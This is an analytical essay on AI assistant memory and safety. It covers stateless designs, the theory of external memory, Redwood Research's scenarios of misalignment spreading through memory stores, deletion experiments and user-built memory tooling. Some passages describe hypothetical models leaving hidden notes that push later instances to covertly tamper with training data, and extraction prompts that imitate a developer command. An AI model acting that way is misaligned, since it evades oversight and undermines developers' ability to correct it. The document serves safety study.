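These arguments appear in several published designs, usually as one part of a larger plan. Bengio and colleagues make the clearest commitment to statelessness in their proposal for a Scientist AI, which would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but take no actions. They want it to keep no memory across queries, so that each query goes to a "fresh instance" and identical queries get identical results. It would reset any internal state it used to read a long question before starting the next. They argue that a persistent state can give a system awareness of its own situation and may lead to hidden goals.

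They acknowledge that a user could easily undo this. She could include the system's answers and new observations in the next query, which would let it update its knowledge between calls. Or she could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have other software carry out the answers. They also consider a hidden agent that tries to work out its situation from clues in the query, and suggest leaving out any mention of the AI.

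The reset is therefore only one of their safeguards. They would also train the system on an objective that does not depend on its effects in the world, ask it questions on the assumption that its answer changes nothing, and have a second instance block harmful answers. A commercial assistant without memory would have few of these protections. By their account, the usual training on instructions and human feedback gives a language model goals, and switching off memory does not remove them.

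The boxed agent of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, looks like another example because it works in separate episodes, but it remembers everything. The design is a mathematical one for an agent that learns from rewards, and it is far too demanding to run. The agent sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards for its answers. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, m, and opening the door ends it, with zero reward for any steps left over. At step j the agent chooses its actions to maximise

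V = E[ r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1) | h ],

where each r is the reward at one step, E means the expected value, and h is the agent's entire history of actions, observations and rewards since the first episode.

The sum of rewards stops at the end of the current episode, while the history h goes back to the first. The agent can therefore use what it learned in episode 3 when it acts in episode 3,000, but it gains nothing from a scheme that pays off after the current episode ends. Cohen and colleagues restrict memory only in the models the agent uses to predict events. They penalise models that need more working memory during an episode, so that the agent comes to favour models in which the outside world stays frozen until the episode ends. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably settle on harmless models eventually, provided that the harmful ones need more memory.

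Their design separates how long an agent remembers from how far ahead its rewards reach, which arguments for withholding memory tend to combine. An agent with a complete memory can have an aim that ends with the episode. An assistant with no memory may have learned in training to favour results that lie months away, in which case the reset interrupts its progress without shortening the aim. The proof also relies on the sealed room, whereas a commercial assistant can send email during a session.

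Drexler lists restarting an AI system from a saved state "to control information retention" as one way to constrain it from outside, alongside limits on its inputs, size and training. He also notes that digital memory lets developers separate learning from performing tasks. A company could thus use the experience of many sessions to improve its models while each deployed copy kept nothing. Redwood Research likewise lists periodic deletion and instances without memory among several countermeasures.

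None of these works proposes withholding memory from an ordinary commercial assistant as a sufficient measure by itself. Drexler says that including a control in his catalogue does not make it necessary or sufficient, and that the AI community should decide which controls to use as it learns which systems fail.

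## The view that withholding memory removes only a convenience

Sceptics reply that an assistant without a memory store can still use records kept elsewhere. It can save a file or add a calendar entry, and the user can bring back yesterday's answer. If any of these can replace the memory store, withholding memory takes up people's time but hardly limits what the assistant can pursue over weeks. The argument starts from a result in the theory of decisions under partial information, which studies agents that cannot see everything relevant to their choices.

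### One mark on a whiteboard

An agent sits in a room with two doors and a screen. The screen shows "left" or "right", each half the time, and then goes blank. The agent then chooses a door, and only the one named on the screen leads to a reward. The agent has no memory, so each action depends only on what it can see at that moment, and a blank screen looks the same whichever word came before it. If the agent takes the left door with probability p, its chance of success is

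½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

for every value of p. A cleverer agent would do no better, because nothing in view carries any information about the word.

If the room has a whiteboard on which the agent can make a single mark, the agent can succeed every time by following a fixed rule. It marks the board if the screen shows "left" and leaves the board alone if the screen shows "right". Once the screen is blank, it takes the left door if it sees a mark and the right door if it doesn't. The agent still has no memory, and each action still depends only on what is in view.

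For an assistant, the blank screen corresponds to the start of a new session, and the board to anything the assistant will read in that session. Suppose the organiser of a conference settled on the town hall rather than the library in last week's session. A note in a project folder, an entry in her calendar, or last week's answer pasted into the new chat would each let the assistant give the right address this week. In the last case, the assistant did not have to leave the mark on purpose, since the organiser copied the answer because she needed it.

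### The general result

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, compared this kind of arrangement to writing a grocery list, tying a string around a finger, or leaving a book by the door to take to work. Each changes what a person will see later, so she can act correctly without remembering anything. Their agent could see a few bits of external memory along with everything else it observed, and its possible actions included setting and clearing those bits. They stated, without proof, that with enough bits the best memoryless rule makes the agent and its memory together behave optimally.

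Their experiments covered only small problems. In one, a cart had to travel to a loading point and back without being able to see whether it was loaded, and a single bit of memory was enough for it to choose the right direction. Both learning methods they tried usually found the shortest route. When they added a second loading point that brought a punishment, one of the methods no longer learned the task reliably.

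Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, supplied the proof. What an agent should do depends on its belief state, meaning the probabilities that its whole history gives to each possible situation. Suppose two histories end in the same view but lead to different belief states. If the memory can always hold something different in the two cases, the best memoryless rule that reads the memory does exactly as well as the best rule that uses the full history. For a memory made of k bits, it is enough that

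k ≥ ⌈log₂ O⌉ + ⌈log₂ A⌉ + ⌈log₂ u⌉,

where O is the number of things the agent might observe, A is the number of actions, u is the largest number of belief states that can lie behind one observation, and the brackets mean rounding up. In the whiteboard example there are three observations ("left", "right" and blank), two actions, and two belief states behind the blank screen, so the formula asks for 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits. One bit was in fact enough, so the formula is a safe allowance and not a minimum.

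The allowance grows slowly. With 1,000 observations, 20 actions and a million belief states, it is only 10 + 5 + 20 = 35 bits, or five characters of plain text. Sceptics consider this the strongest objection to limiting an assistant by shrinking its memory, because a very short note can distinguish a very large number of situations.

The same theory explains why some people want to withhold memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite a 1994 result that the best memoryless rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule with access to history. Memory can therefore matter a great deal, and the sceptic claims only that the agent can get it from somewhere other than a store its maker provides.

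### Language models that read their own notes

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, applied a similar idea to a language model. A model that reads inputs of limited length and always gives the same answer to the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a list of named values outside the model. A short program took the next prompt from the list, passed it to the model, and saved any values the model's answer assigned. With the right prompts, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can in principle carry out any computation. The model's weights did not change, and the program did nothing more complicated than match patterns in text.

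Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) ran a more practical test in *The Markovian Thinker*. They had a small model reason about mathematics problems in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, software cleared the context window and restarted the model with the original question and the last few thousand tokens it had written. Over training, the model learned to end each chunk with text that let it continue. It reasoned for up to 24,000 tokens this way and matched or outperformed a version trained to keep all 24,000 in context. Existing reasoning models with up to 120 billion parameters could often reason this way without extra training.

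Current models can continue a line of work from a short piece of their own text. But in this experiment, each restart took place within a single problem, and the software always copied the text across. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would leave itself a note, or look for one, if nobody had arranged for it to.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, came closer to that question with much simpler agents. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier observation took place, such as a folded page corner that shows a reader has stopped there. They prove that any history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one entry without losing information about what comes next. They then trained small learning agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Agents of one type with fewer than 256 adjustable weights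 per action failed to reach the goal, but reached it reliably when they could see the shortest path.

In another version, a fading trail appeared wherever the agent had been. The trail raised total reward at nearly every agent size, although the improvement was statistically significant at only one. The reward did not encourage agents to use the trail, and Martin and colleagues conclude that external memory can arise unintentionally. This is reason to doubt that an assistant needs training in note-taking before it benefits from old files. But the grid produced the trail automatically, so the agents never had to decide to write anything. The study also measured how large an agent had to be, which is different from how long a language model can pursue a project.

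### The user remembers the goal

Most of the goals an assistant works toward belong to someone else. The organiser wants a conference in May, and she will still want it next Monday even if the assistant has no record of it. Bengio and colleagues think a goal-directed system needs persistent state. Here the organiser keeps that state in her head and supplies it each time she opens a session. Without memory, she has to restate up to 225 facts over her ten weeks, but the conference still takes place.

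Ordinary software works similarly. An online shop's web servers typically keep nothing between requests, yet an order moves from payment to dispatch to refund over several weeks because a database stores its status. Nobody would expect clearing the servers' memory more thoroughly to limit how long a customer's dispute with the shop could last.

By the same argument, withholding memory does little more than inconvenience a person who brings a harmful goal. Someone planning a fraud over six weeks knows the plan and can explain the relevant part in each conversation, perhaps more safely than if the assistant kept a record that investigators could find.

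People who would withhold memory can accept all of this, because their main worry is an aim that no user gave the assistant. The user has no reason to carry such an aim from one session to the next. She may still do so by accident if she pastes in an answer that contains it, but she can read the answer first. If an assistant had suggested an unneeded payment to a consultant, the organiser might well drop that line when she copied the plan into a new chat. If a background process summarises her chats while she is away, she has no such chance. This protection depends on how carefully people read what they paste, and many paste long answers without rereading them.

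The argument weakens further when an operator (the business or developer that deploys the assistant) sets a goal once and leaves a scaffold to restart the sessions. No person then remembers the progress, and the operator may not look at the work for weeks.

### Pressure to put memory back

Even if withholding memory did limit an assistant, sceptics doubt that companies would keep doing it. Their argument follows Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against the idea that people could avoid the dangers of AI by building only "tool" systems. Such systems give answers and leave every action to a human. Google Maps, the standard example, proposes a route and the driver decides whether to take it.

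Branwen argues on economic grounds that people want results, not advice. A human who approves each step also limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, removing every other delay can only double its speed. The same applies to memory. Suppose the organiser spends ten minutes of an hour-long session restating facts. If a better model cuts the other fifty minutes to five, restating rises from a sixth of the session to two-thirds. Without memory, restating facts therefore takes up a larger share of the work as assistants improve, even though the number of minutes stays the same.

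Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at answering. A system that chooses what to look at, how long to compute and which outside resources to use, including long-term memories, will outperform one that must take its input as given. An agent can always decline to act and simply be a tool, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. Toro Icarte and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with a memory can always ignore it.

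Both proofs compare the best possible systems, but real systems may not learn when not to use an ability. Branwen notes that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help. In 2024, ChatGPT's notes made some answers worse, as when a note about an old trip to Singapore affected its answer to a request for takeaway in California.

Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that laboratories try to make their systems act because users want them to and because it makes business sense. The spread of memory among the large companies since 2024 fits this account, although the exceptions for customers with health-privacy contracts show that the law can override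 this pressure. Drexler disagrees with Branwen and expects narrow, task-focused services to win on economic grounds.

Competitive pressure is also a weaker objection than it seems, because it predicts only that withholding memory will be expensive for a company that does it alone, not whether the measure would work if every company had to adopt it.

### What the equivalence requires

The mathematical result has conditions, and a company that withholds memory may be able to break some of them.

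To use its surroundings as memory, an agent must be able to write to them and later see what it wrote. In the proof by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the memory is part of what the agent observes at every step. *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* (2024) contains a theorem about general computation that similarly requires "reliable history access". A file that no later session opens does not meet this requirement. In a chat without tools, an assistant can store information only in the user's memory and in whatever the user chooses to keep. An agent with a mailbox or a code repository can write in many places, and it may well return to them in its next task.

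Unreliable notes are better than no notes but worse than reliable ones. Suppose that in the whiteboard room someone wipes the board before the choice with probability e. The agent then succeeds with probability 1 − e/2, because it fails only when the word was "left" and the board was wiped. If e is 20%, it succeeds 90% of the time. It gets ten such choices in a row right about 35% of the time, compared with about 0.1% with no board and 100% with a reliable one.

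The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a stray aim over four independent sessions, where the chance was 1 in 100 million with no store and 1 in 100 with a perfect one. If the aim instead leaves a trace in ordinary files, and each later session has a one-in-ten chance of finding the trace and taking up the aim, the overall chance is about 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. That is a thousand times higher than with no traces and a thousand times lower than with the perfect store. Whether withholding memory is a nuisance or a real restraint depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure, which is invented here and cannot be derived from the theory.

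Capacity is the least promising condition to challenge, because 35 bits can distinguish about 34 billion possibilities. A limit on the length of notes would still matter for work that depends on many exact details, such as a large program.

The agent must also learn to use its notes, which can be hard. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested agents on a small game in which an invisible force pulls the player away from a reward until the player presses a button. One bit of memory is enough to record whether the force is off, but agents trained with either of two common methods did not learn to use the bit consistently. One difficulty was that an agent could record that the force was off before pressing the button and then act on the false note. Agents did better when they could save only observations they had actually made. The researchers also constructed a task in which one gradual-improvement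 method settles on an inferior strategy no matter how many bits of memory the agent has.

These agents started with no knowledge of language and had to discover what a bit might mean by trial and error. A language model can already read "the town hall is booked" and act on it, so this condition offers less protection now than it did in those experiments. False notes are still a problem for language models.

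### A measure that only adds cost

Withholding memory may still be worthwhile even if people can rebuild it. Many users never change a default setting, and developers will build and maintain a memory store only where it is worth the effort. Without built-in memory, long-lived state would therefore exist mainly where somebody had a reason for it, instead of in every account. This argument fails if the dangerous cases are also the ones where developers are most determined to build memory, and they have the strongest reason to build it for long-running autonomous agents.

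Withholding memory might also make stored information easier to see. People can read, correct and delete a developer's folder of notes or a user's pasted summary, while ChatGPT's users can see only part of the profile that OpenAI's software keeps on them. But withholding memory could also make information harder to see, because useful information may end up in sent mail, code comments and thousands of private databases that the provider cannot inspect. A single official store gives a safety team one place to look. The effect depends on where people put the information instead and whether anyone reads it there.

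### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most direct test would run the same multi-session tasks under four conditions: a provider's store, no store and nowhere else to write, no store but ordinary files and email, and no store but a user's own notes. If agents with ordinary files did nearly as well as agents with a store, the sceptics would be right about agents. If they did little better than agents with neither, the equivalence would matter little in practice, even if it held in theory. The condition with a user's notes would measure how much of the store's benefit is convenience.

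A second test would measure the one-in-ten figure. Researchers could give one session an odd but harmless aim, such as favouring a particular supplier, let it work normally, and then start fresh sessions with the same files without mentioning the aim. They could then count how often later sessions took it up, to see how well an unwanted aim survives without an official store. Running the later sessions with the files wiped would also help, because an aim that came back anyway would have to come from the weights or the instructions.

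Business accounts where memory is off by default could show what people do when a company withholds it. If most of those customers build or buy a replacement within months, withholding memory mainly changes who stores it. If most do without, the default has a real effect, but we would still need to know whether the few who rebuild memory are the ones running agents for weeks at a time.

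## The view that memory should be supplied in a limited form

A third group accepts that companies will keep adding memory because people want it, but thinks memory could make an assistant more dangerous. This group thinks the debate should focus on how companies build the memory store, including which sessions can read it and how long notes last.

### Beliefs that change how values apply

Herd (2025) begins *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* by asking the reader to imagine an office worker with Henry Molaison's kind of amnesia. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) The worker could follow written instructions but would be no better at the job after a month. Even data entry goes better once someone has noticed the common errors, and a colleague can help with a tip such as "watch that these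 two fields aren't reversed". If the worker can't remember such tips, a supervisor has to put every one in the instructions. Memory also saves computation, because an agent without it would have to solve Monday's awkward problem again on Tuesday, and might fail.

Herd therefore expected developers to build memory, and they have. In April 2025 he knew of no agent that managed its own long-term memory, and he attributed this more to agents' general incompetence than to a lack of storage methods. Anthropic now sells memory stores that agents can edit themselves.

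The second half of Herd's argument is that some beliefs change what an agent's existing values require, though most of what it learns, such as which folder a report belongs in, only makes it better at its work. He compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Similarly, an assistant trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might save a note concluding that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. Its weights would not change, but it would apply the same values to different cases.

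A filter that blocked notes about values would miss that one, because it reads as a fact about a category. Ordinary notes can have the same effect. "The treasurer speaks for the organiser on spending" would help an assistant plan a conference, but it would also change whose instructions the assistant followed. Herd thinks it would be ideal to stop an agent from learning such things, but sees no neat way to separate them from the learning that makes memory useful.

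He had little evidence that this already happens. He cited reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model took on a persona called Nova and claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but said he had not studied or reproduced them. He did not assume that change would be for the worse, since an agent that reflects on its beliefs might become more consistent in a good direction or a bad one. He proposed testing for shifts in beliefs in simple text-based environments, where the agents would not need to be competent for a shift to show.

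### How a store could spread a rare disposition

Alex Mallen described a more specific danger in the May 2025 Redwood Research post mentioned earlier. In his example, a model sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually this has little effect, and the model might just replace some filler text with more pleasant filler. But occasionally it writes a prominent note urging later instances to improve the welfare of AI systems, and stores it in a memory bank that people cannot read. Later instances retrieve the note, and some act on it or add their own. Eventually the concern might become strong enough to motivate instances to covertly tamper with the data that the developer uses to train its next model.

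Mallen also gives a reason to expect dangerous aims in particular to spread this way. A model has reason to influence later instances only if it has an aim that outlasts the session, such as one that needs months of work, so it is more likely to write notes that serve long-term aims.

Suppose 50 later sessions read each such note before it disappears, and each session has a 4% chance of writing a similar one. Each note then leads to two more on average, and the tenth round produces about 1,000 new notes. If only 20 sessions read each note, it leads to 0.8 of a note on average, and the chain dies out after about five notes in total. These numbers are invented, but they show why a partial limit might be enough. The limit only has to keep each note from leading to more than one other on average, which is easier than stopping every note.

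Mallen presented all this as speculative. He did not know whether the aims would spread through a memory bank, shared documents or continued training, and he thought research on countermeasures would be more productive once models used long-term memory better.

Notes may also be less dangerous than training, because training adjusts the weights over a vast number of attempts, while a note only changes the input to a model whose weights stay fixed. If training has not produced a power-seeking aim, a few lines of text may be unlikely to produce one. Notes might more easily spread faults that developers have already seen in training, such as careless work or gaming tests. However, an agent in real use works on projects that later instances will continue, so influencing those instances could help with its current task. An isolated training exercise usually has no later work to influence.

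Mallen returned to the subject in 2026 in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. By then he considered the spread of misalignment after release the most plausible near-term way for a model to come to work consistently against its developer. A model that changes after release does not first have to deceive its testers. He still thought this outcome "still quite unlikely right now" because current models are unreliable and poor at stealth and long plans.

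His one real example is a period when Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X. The case shows an odd trait spreading during use, but it is weak evidence about memory stores. The trait spread through public posts that later sessions read, so withholding a memory store would not have prevented it. The behavior was also conspicuous, and nothing suggests a long-term plan.

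Mallen also checked whether companies considered this kind of spread in the safety reports they publish with new models, and found an explicit analysis only in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. Anthropic was reassured mainly because Mythos was not good enough at making and hiding long-term plans. Mallen agreed but expected this to change soon, and he complained that the report's overall risk assessment did not reflect the analysis.

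### Readable notes

The first limit is to keep memory in plain text, so that staff or software could search for notes like the one in Mallen's example. This limit is easy to meet at present because the main commercial assistants already store memories as text. Many systems also convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, to find passages similar to a request, but the passage they retrieve is still readable. A future store might hold vectors from the model's internal calculations with no corresponding text. If such a store worked much better, a company that kept to text would fall behind, and Mallen warns that this limit may be uncompetitive.

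Text that people can read may also affect a model in ways they don't notice. Mallen suspects that models could easily pass on bad aims in innocent-looking text. He points to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. That finding came from changing a model's weights, so it is only suggestive evidence about the effect of notes that a model reads. People also can't read the profiles of millions of users, so other software has to do most of the checking.

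### Separate stores

If each user or project has its own store, a bad note in one cannot reach the others. It might still produce copies of itself, but only where the same user's sessions read them. Separate stores are less convenient for users, since an organiser with two conferences would have to explain her preferences twice. They also hurt the company, because a lesson that one agent learns cannot help the rest, and that kind of learning is much of what makes Herd's agents employable.

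Giving each project a separate memory store does little to limit how long a plan can run. The store lasts as long as the project, so an assistant pursuing an aim that needs six months of notes can keep them there. Instances with separate stores may also still be able to exchange information through a shared mailbox or code repository.

Writers on technology policy favor separate memory stores for other reasons. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, praises the project memory in ChatGPT and Claude because people's acquaintances normally know them in different ways, which limits how much influence any one acquaintance has. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, wants users to be able to divide memory by subject, so that an assistant uses what it knows about their health only when they ask for health advice. Software would then have to identify the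 subject of each request, and some requests, such as one for an email to an employer about sick leave, have two.

### Expiry and deletion

A company could erase each store on a schedule, or give each note an expiry date. In the example above, this would reduce the number of sessions that read a note from 50 to 20. A complete wipe every four weeks would also interrupt any plan that needed longer, unless something else recorded its progress. But it would remove useful notes too. If the wipe came after the conference organiser's fourth session, she might have to restate 20 facts at the fifth.

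Expiry dates are less restrictive but easier to get around, because a note that the assistant rewrites before it expires may get a new date. To prevent that, the software would have to track where each note came from and count from the original's date.

Deletion also has to reach every copy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested this on a system that saved past conversations as the user's own words, as a list of key facts or as one-sentence summaries, and later retrieved the passages closest to a question. They planted random codes in the conversations, each introduced as the user's "private session token". There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so a model that reproduced the right one had almost certainly got it from memory. They tried to extract the codes by asking for them outright, asking what the model recalled about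 the user, and imitating a developer's debugging command.

Storing summaries leaked much less than storing full text. Over 500 conversation histories, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, revealed the code in 73% of attempts when its memory held the user's own words and 29% when it held key facts. With key facts, its score on ordinary questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%.

Chen and colleagues then compared five ways of handling a deletion request. One was a control that deleted nothing, and another removed the code only from the original text. The other three also changed the summaries, by rewriting them from the cleaned text, purging the code from every copy, or replacing it with a redaction marker. With key facts in the store, Gemma still revealed the code in about 21% of cases when it was removed only from the original, the same as when nothing was deleted. GPT-4o-mini,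 a small OpenAI model, revealed it in 22%. The three methods that also changed the summaries reduced the figure to zero.

The summaries had kept the code in only about a fifth of cases, and in those cases deleting the original had essentially no effect. Describing this as 20% of deletions failing, as is sometimes done, understates the problem. The zeros are probably optimistic, because the deletion test covered only 50 instances and the software knew exactly which string to remove. The researchers also counted only exact reproductions of the code, and they point out that real requests concern facts that can survive in other words.

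Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested more realistic requests. They generated long conversation histories for 50 invented users and inserted 135 requests to forget something. A request might cover a single fact, everything medical, or an unstated conclusion that followed from what the user had said. Each history had a control copy without the requests, so a system got no credit for "forgetting" a fact it had never stated.

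None of the six memory systems, running on up to three different models, passed more than two of the 135 requests to forget a fact. The standard was strict, since a system had to withhold the fact under five kinds of trick question, still learn similar facts afterwards, and keep unrelated memories intact. But the systems also did poorly on direct questions, the simplest part of the test. The best of them, LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, treated the fact as forgotten in about 41% of direct questions. On GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem withheld too much, and answered only 20% of the questions about facts that nobody had asked it to forget.

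The simplest system saved the request to forget as another memory. Systems did better when the user replaced a fact with a new one. They usually answered with the new value, but the old value stayed in the store and trick questions could make the system reveal it.

Neither study tested ChatGPT or Claude, whose deletion may work better or worse. Deletion on request also works poorly against an unwanted aim, because someone has to know about the aim to ask for its removal. A scheduled wipe of the whole store avoids this problem, and no one has to choose what to remove. The wipe still has to cover the summaries, and for agents with tools, as Xie and colleagues note, information may also remain in caches, logs and outside services.

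### Sessions and reviewers without the store

A company could also run some sessions without memory. If half the sessions in the earlier example neither read nor wrote notes, only 25 would read each note, and each note would lead to one new note on average. The company would therefore have to deny memory to more than half its sessions for the notes to die out, which would be a large loss of convenience.

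A small number of sessions without memory would be more useful for comparison. The company could send the same request to one instance with the memory store and one without it, and investigate when the answers differed in a worrying way. This would take extra computing and produce many harmless differences, since memory is supposed to change answers.

Mallen suggests a reviewer that works on the same principle, a copy of the model that checks the agent's actions but cannot read its notes, and so cannot be misled by them. Suppose an agent's notes wrongly record that the organiser approved a £900 payment to a consultant. A reviewer that shared those notes would probably allow the payment. Without them, though, the reviewer could not recognise payments the organiser had approved, and might block them or allow every payment. Showing it the organiser's original messages would help where those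 exist. The reviewer still has the same weights as the agent, so it may share any aim that comes from training. It is also more expensive to run, because it has to process the text separately.

Mallen's other suggestions leave memory as it is. Since the model behaved well at the start, the company could ask it to check the memory store for signs that an aim is spreading, or to help build artificial memory stores for testing. But a model that reads a persuasive note may endorse the note and not report it. The company could also repeat its safety tests throughout deployment, if it could spare the staff from work on the next model.

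He judged that help from the model itself, repeated testing and a reviewer without memory might remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. He did not include separate stores or periodic deletion among these measures, which suggests that he thought limiting memory itself would reduce performance more or be less effective. These judgments are not based on experiments.

### Inspection by users

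Joshi calls memory a "governance surface", a point where users, companies and policymakers can all influence how an assistant behaves. A user can read a stored memory such as "prefers morning meetings" and say whether it is true, which she can hardly do with a model's weights. She knows her own life better than the company does and can correct mistakes as she finds them.

In 2025, Joshi asked ChatGPT what it knew about the writer's personal life, and the answer did not match the list of saved memories. Joshi also told it repeatedly to ask questions one at a time. The instruction appeared in the saved memories, but the assistant did not reliably follow it. The list was therefore incomplete and an unreliable guide to how the assistant would behave. ChatGPT's memory has changed since then, but its summary page still leaves things out.

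Even a complete list would help only if users read it. They might catch a wrong date or an illness they never mentioned, but they would be less likely to notice a slightly odd preference that looked harmless alone. Only the company could see that the same preference had turned up in thousands of other people's stores. If an agent runs for weeks without supervision, there may be no user looking at its notes.

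### What governments and policy groups ask for

Governments already regulate memory stores through privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. It also gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances, and to receive a portable copy of data they have provided. California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives similar rights to deletion and a copy. Both laws predate assistants that keep profiles of their users, and only partly suit them. European data protection authorities have interpreted the right to portability to exclude conclusions a company draws from someone's data, which would leave out much of a profile written by a background process.

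*The Future of Personal AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) held with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business. It proposes a single memory that the user controls and any assistant can consult with her permission. Entries would be readable and would record their source and date, and a log would show which assistant had read or changed them. The store would separate what a user said from what a model inferred. An assistant would get only the entries its task required, so a pupil who switched mathematics apps could share only her progress in mathematics. The report argues that European and Californian portability rights point towards such a system, but that the technology to make those rights meaningful does not yet exist at scale.

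The reasons given are privacy and the danger that a few companies will hold everyone's personal history. Ireri is more concerned with manipulation, citing experiments in which personalised messages were more persuasive, and asks companies to explain what they store and get meaningful consent. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation, comes closer to the safety argument. It advises developers to disable, encrypt or purge memory they no longer need, partly so that dangerous queries and old tool outputs do not carry over into later sessions. This advice addresses leaks and attacks, though, not aims that arise in the model.

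Many of these measures would also help with unwanted aims. Shorter retention would break up long plans, and a log of changes would help investigators trace an unwanted note to the session that wrote it. Portability would make the problem worse, because a record that moves with the user also carries any unwanted note into the next company's assistant. The first company could delete the note from its own store, but not from a copy the user had already exported.

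## How easily memory can be added from outside the model

Expiry dates, separate stores and change logs limit only a memory store that the model's provider runs. A developer who keeps an assistant's notes in her own files avoids these limits, and she can add notes to a model whose provider offers no memory. If that takes an afternoon and costs pennies, withholding the official feature mostly affects people who would not bother to build their own.

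### The parts of an added memory

Software that adds memory from outside the model has to write down what happened in a session, store the text, select the parts relevant to the next session, and insert them into the context window. If the agent works without a person, the software also needs a loop or timer to start the next session. The pseudocode below outlines, in near-English, a program that does all of this for the conference assistant that runs every Monday.

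```
every Monday at 09:00:                              # timer
    task   = "Take the next step in planning the conference."
    notes  = read("notes.txt")                      # store
    chosen = select(notes, task, limit=2000)        # select
    text   = chosen + task                          # insert
    reply  = model(text)
    while reply asks for a tool:
        text  = text + reply + run_tool(reply)
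        reply = model(text)
    new = model(text + reply + "What should the next session know?")
    append("notes.txt", new)                        # write
```

Here `select` picks at most 2,000 tokens of notes, and `run_tool` carries out the model's tool calls, such as sending an email. The loop in the middle is the same in any agent, with or without memory. Without the lines that handle notes, the program would still run, but every Monday's session would start with only the same one-line task.

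The provider sees only the text that the three lines calling `model` send to its servers. The file, the selection rule and the timer stay on the developer's computer. Ordinary software writes the notes and reads them back, as the theoretical result about external memory requires, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them.

The outline is crude. It only adds notes, so by May the file would contain every superseded budget, much like ChatGPT's 2024 note about Singapore. It doesn't check whether a note is true, and a crash halfway through a session would lose that session's progress. A reliable memory takes much more work, but these few lines are enough for the assistant to know it has already invited the six speakers.

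### What it costs to insert the notes

Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, far more than the organiser's page of notes. The table applies the list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* to a program that sends the notes once per session.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | 2,000 tokens, once | Every week for a year | Every half hour for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | 1.6 cents | $0.83 | $280 |
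| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | 0.8 cents | $0.42 | $140 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | 0.4 cents | $0.21 | $70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | 0.02 cents | $0.01 | $3.50 |

A working session costs more than this because the program resends the whole text each time it calls the model. Over 20 calls, the notes add up to 40,000 tokens, or 16 cents on Opus 5.5. Caching removes most of that cost. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes and, on this model, a twentieth of the normal price to reuse it. If the calls follow one another closely, the notes cost 1 cent for the first call and about 0.8 cents for the other 19 combined. Writing 500 tokens of new notes adds another cent, since output costs $20 per million tokens.

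The total is just under 3 cents a session, or $1.44 for a year of weekly sessions. Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session on the same model costs 58 cents, so memory would add about 5% to the cost. The notes would take up 0.2% of a million-token context window. Price might discourage someone who wants an expensive model to check its notes every half hour, but she could use a cheaper model for the checks.

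### A file that the assistant reads at the start

The simplest version of `select` returns the whole file. Project instruction files already work this way. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding assistants, read a text file in the project's folder when a session begins. The file usually contains instructions, such as how to run the tests or which conventions to follow, but an agent with permission to edit the folder can edit this file too. If it adds "the login page is finished, the payment page is next", the file also becomes a memory store, without anyone installing anything.

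OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can run on their own computers, keeps its memory in plain text files, and its documentation states that "there is no hidden state". One file holds the user's preferences, and another holds lasting facts and decisions. OpenClaw loads both at the start of a session. It also keeps a file of notes for each day, and a new session normally begins with today's and yesterday's. If the file of lasting facts grows too long, OpenClaw loads only a shortened copy, so the assistant can miss a fact that is still in the full file.

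Other software around the model helps maintain these files. Before OpenClaw compacts a long conversation, it runs an extra turn, hidden from the user, that reminds the model to save anything important. A scheduled process, which OpenClaw also calls dreaming, moves material from the daily notes to the lasting ones if the assistant has recalled it often enough and in response to varied questions. It excludes material from untrusted sources and writes a summary of its changes for people to review.

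OpenClaw can also import the notes that Codex, Claude Code and Hermes (an open-source assistant from Nous Research) keep on a user's computer. If one of those products dropped its memory feature, its users could move their notes to OpenClaw.

### Retrieval by similarity

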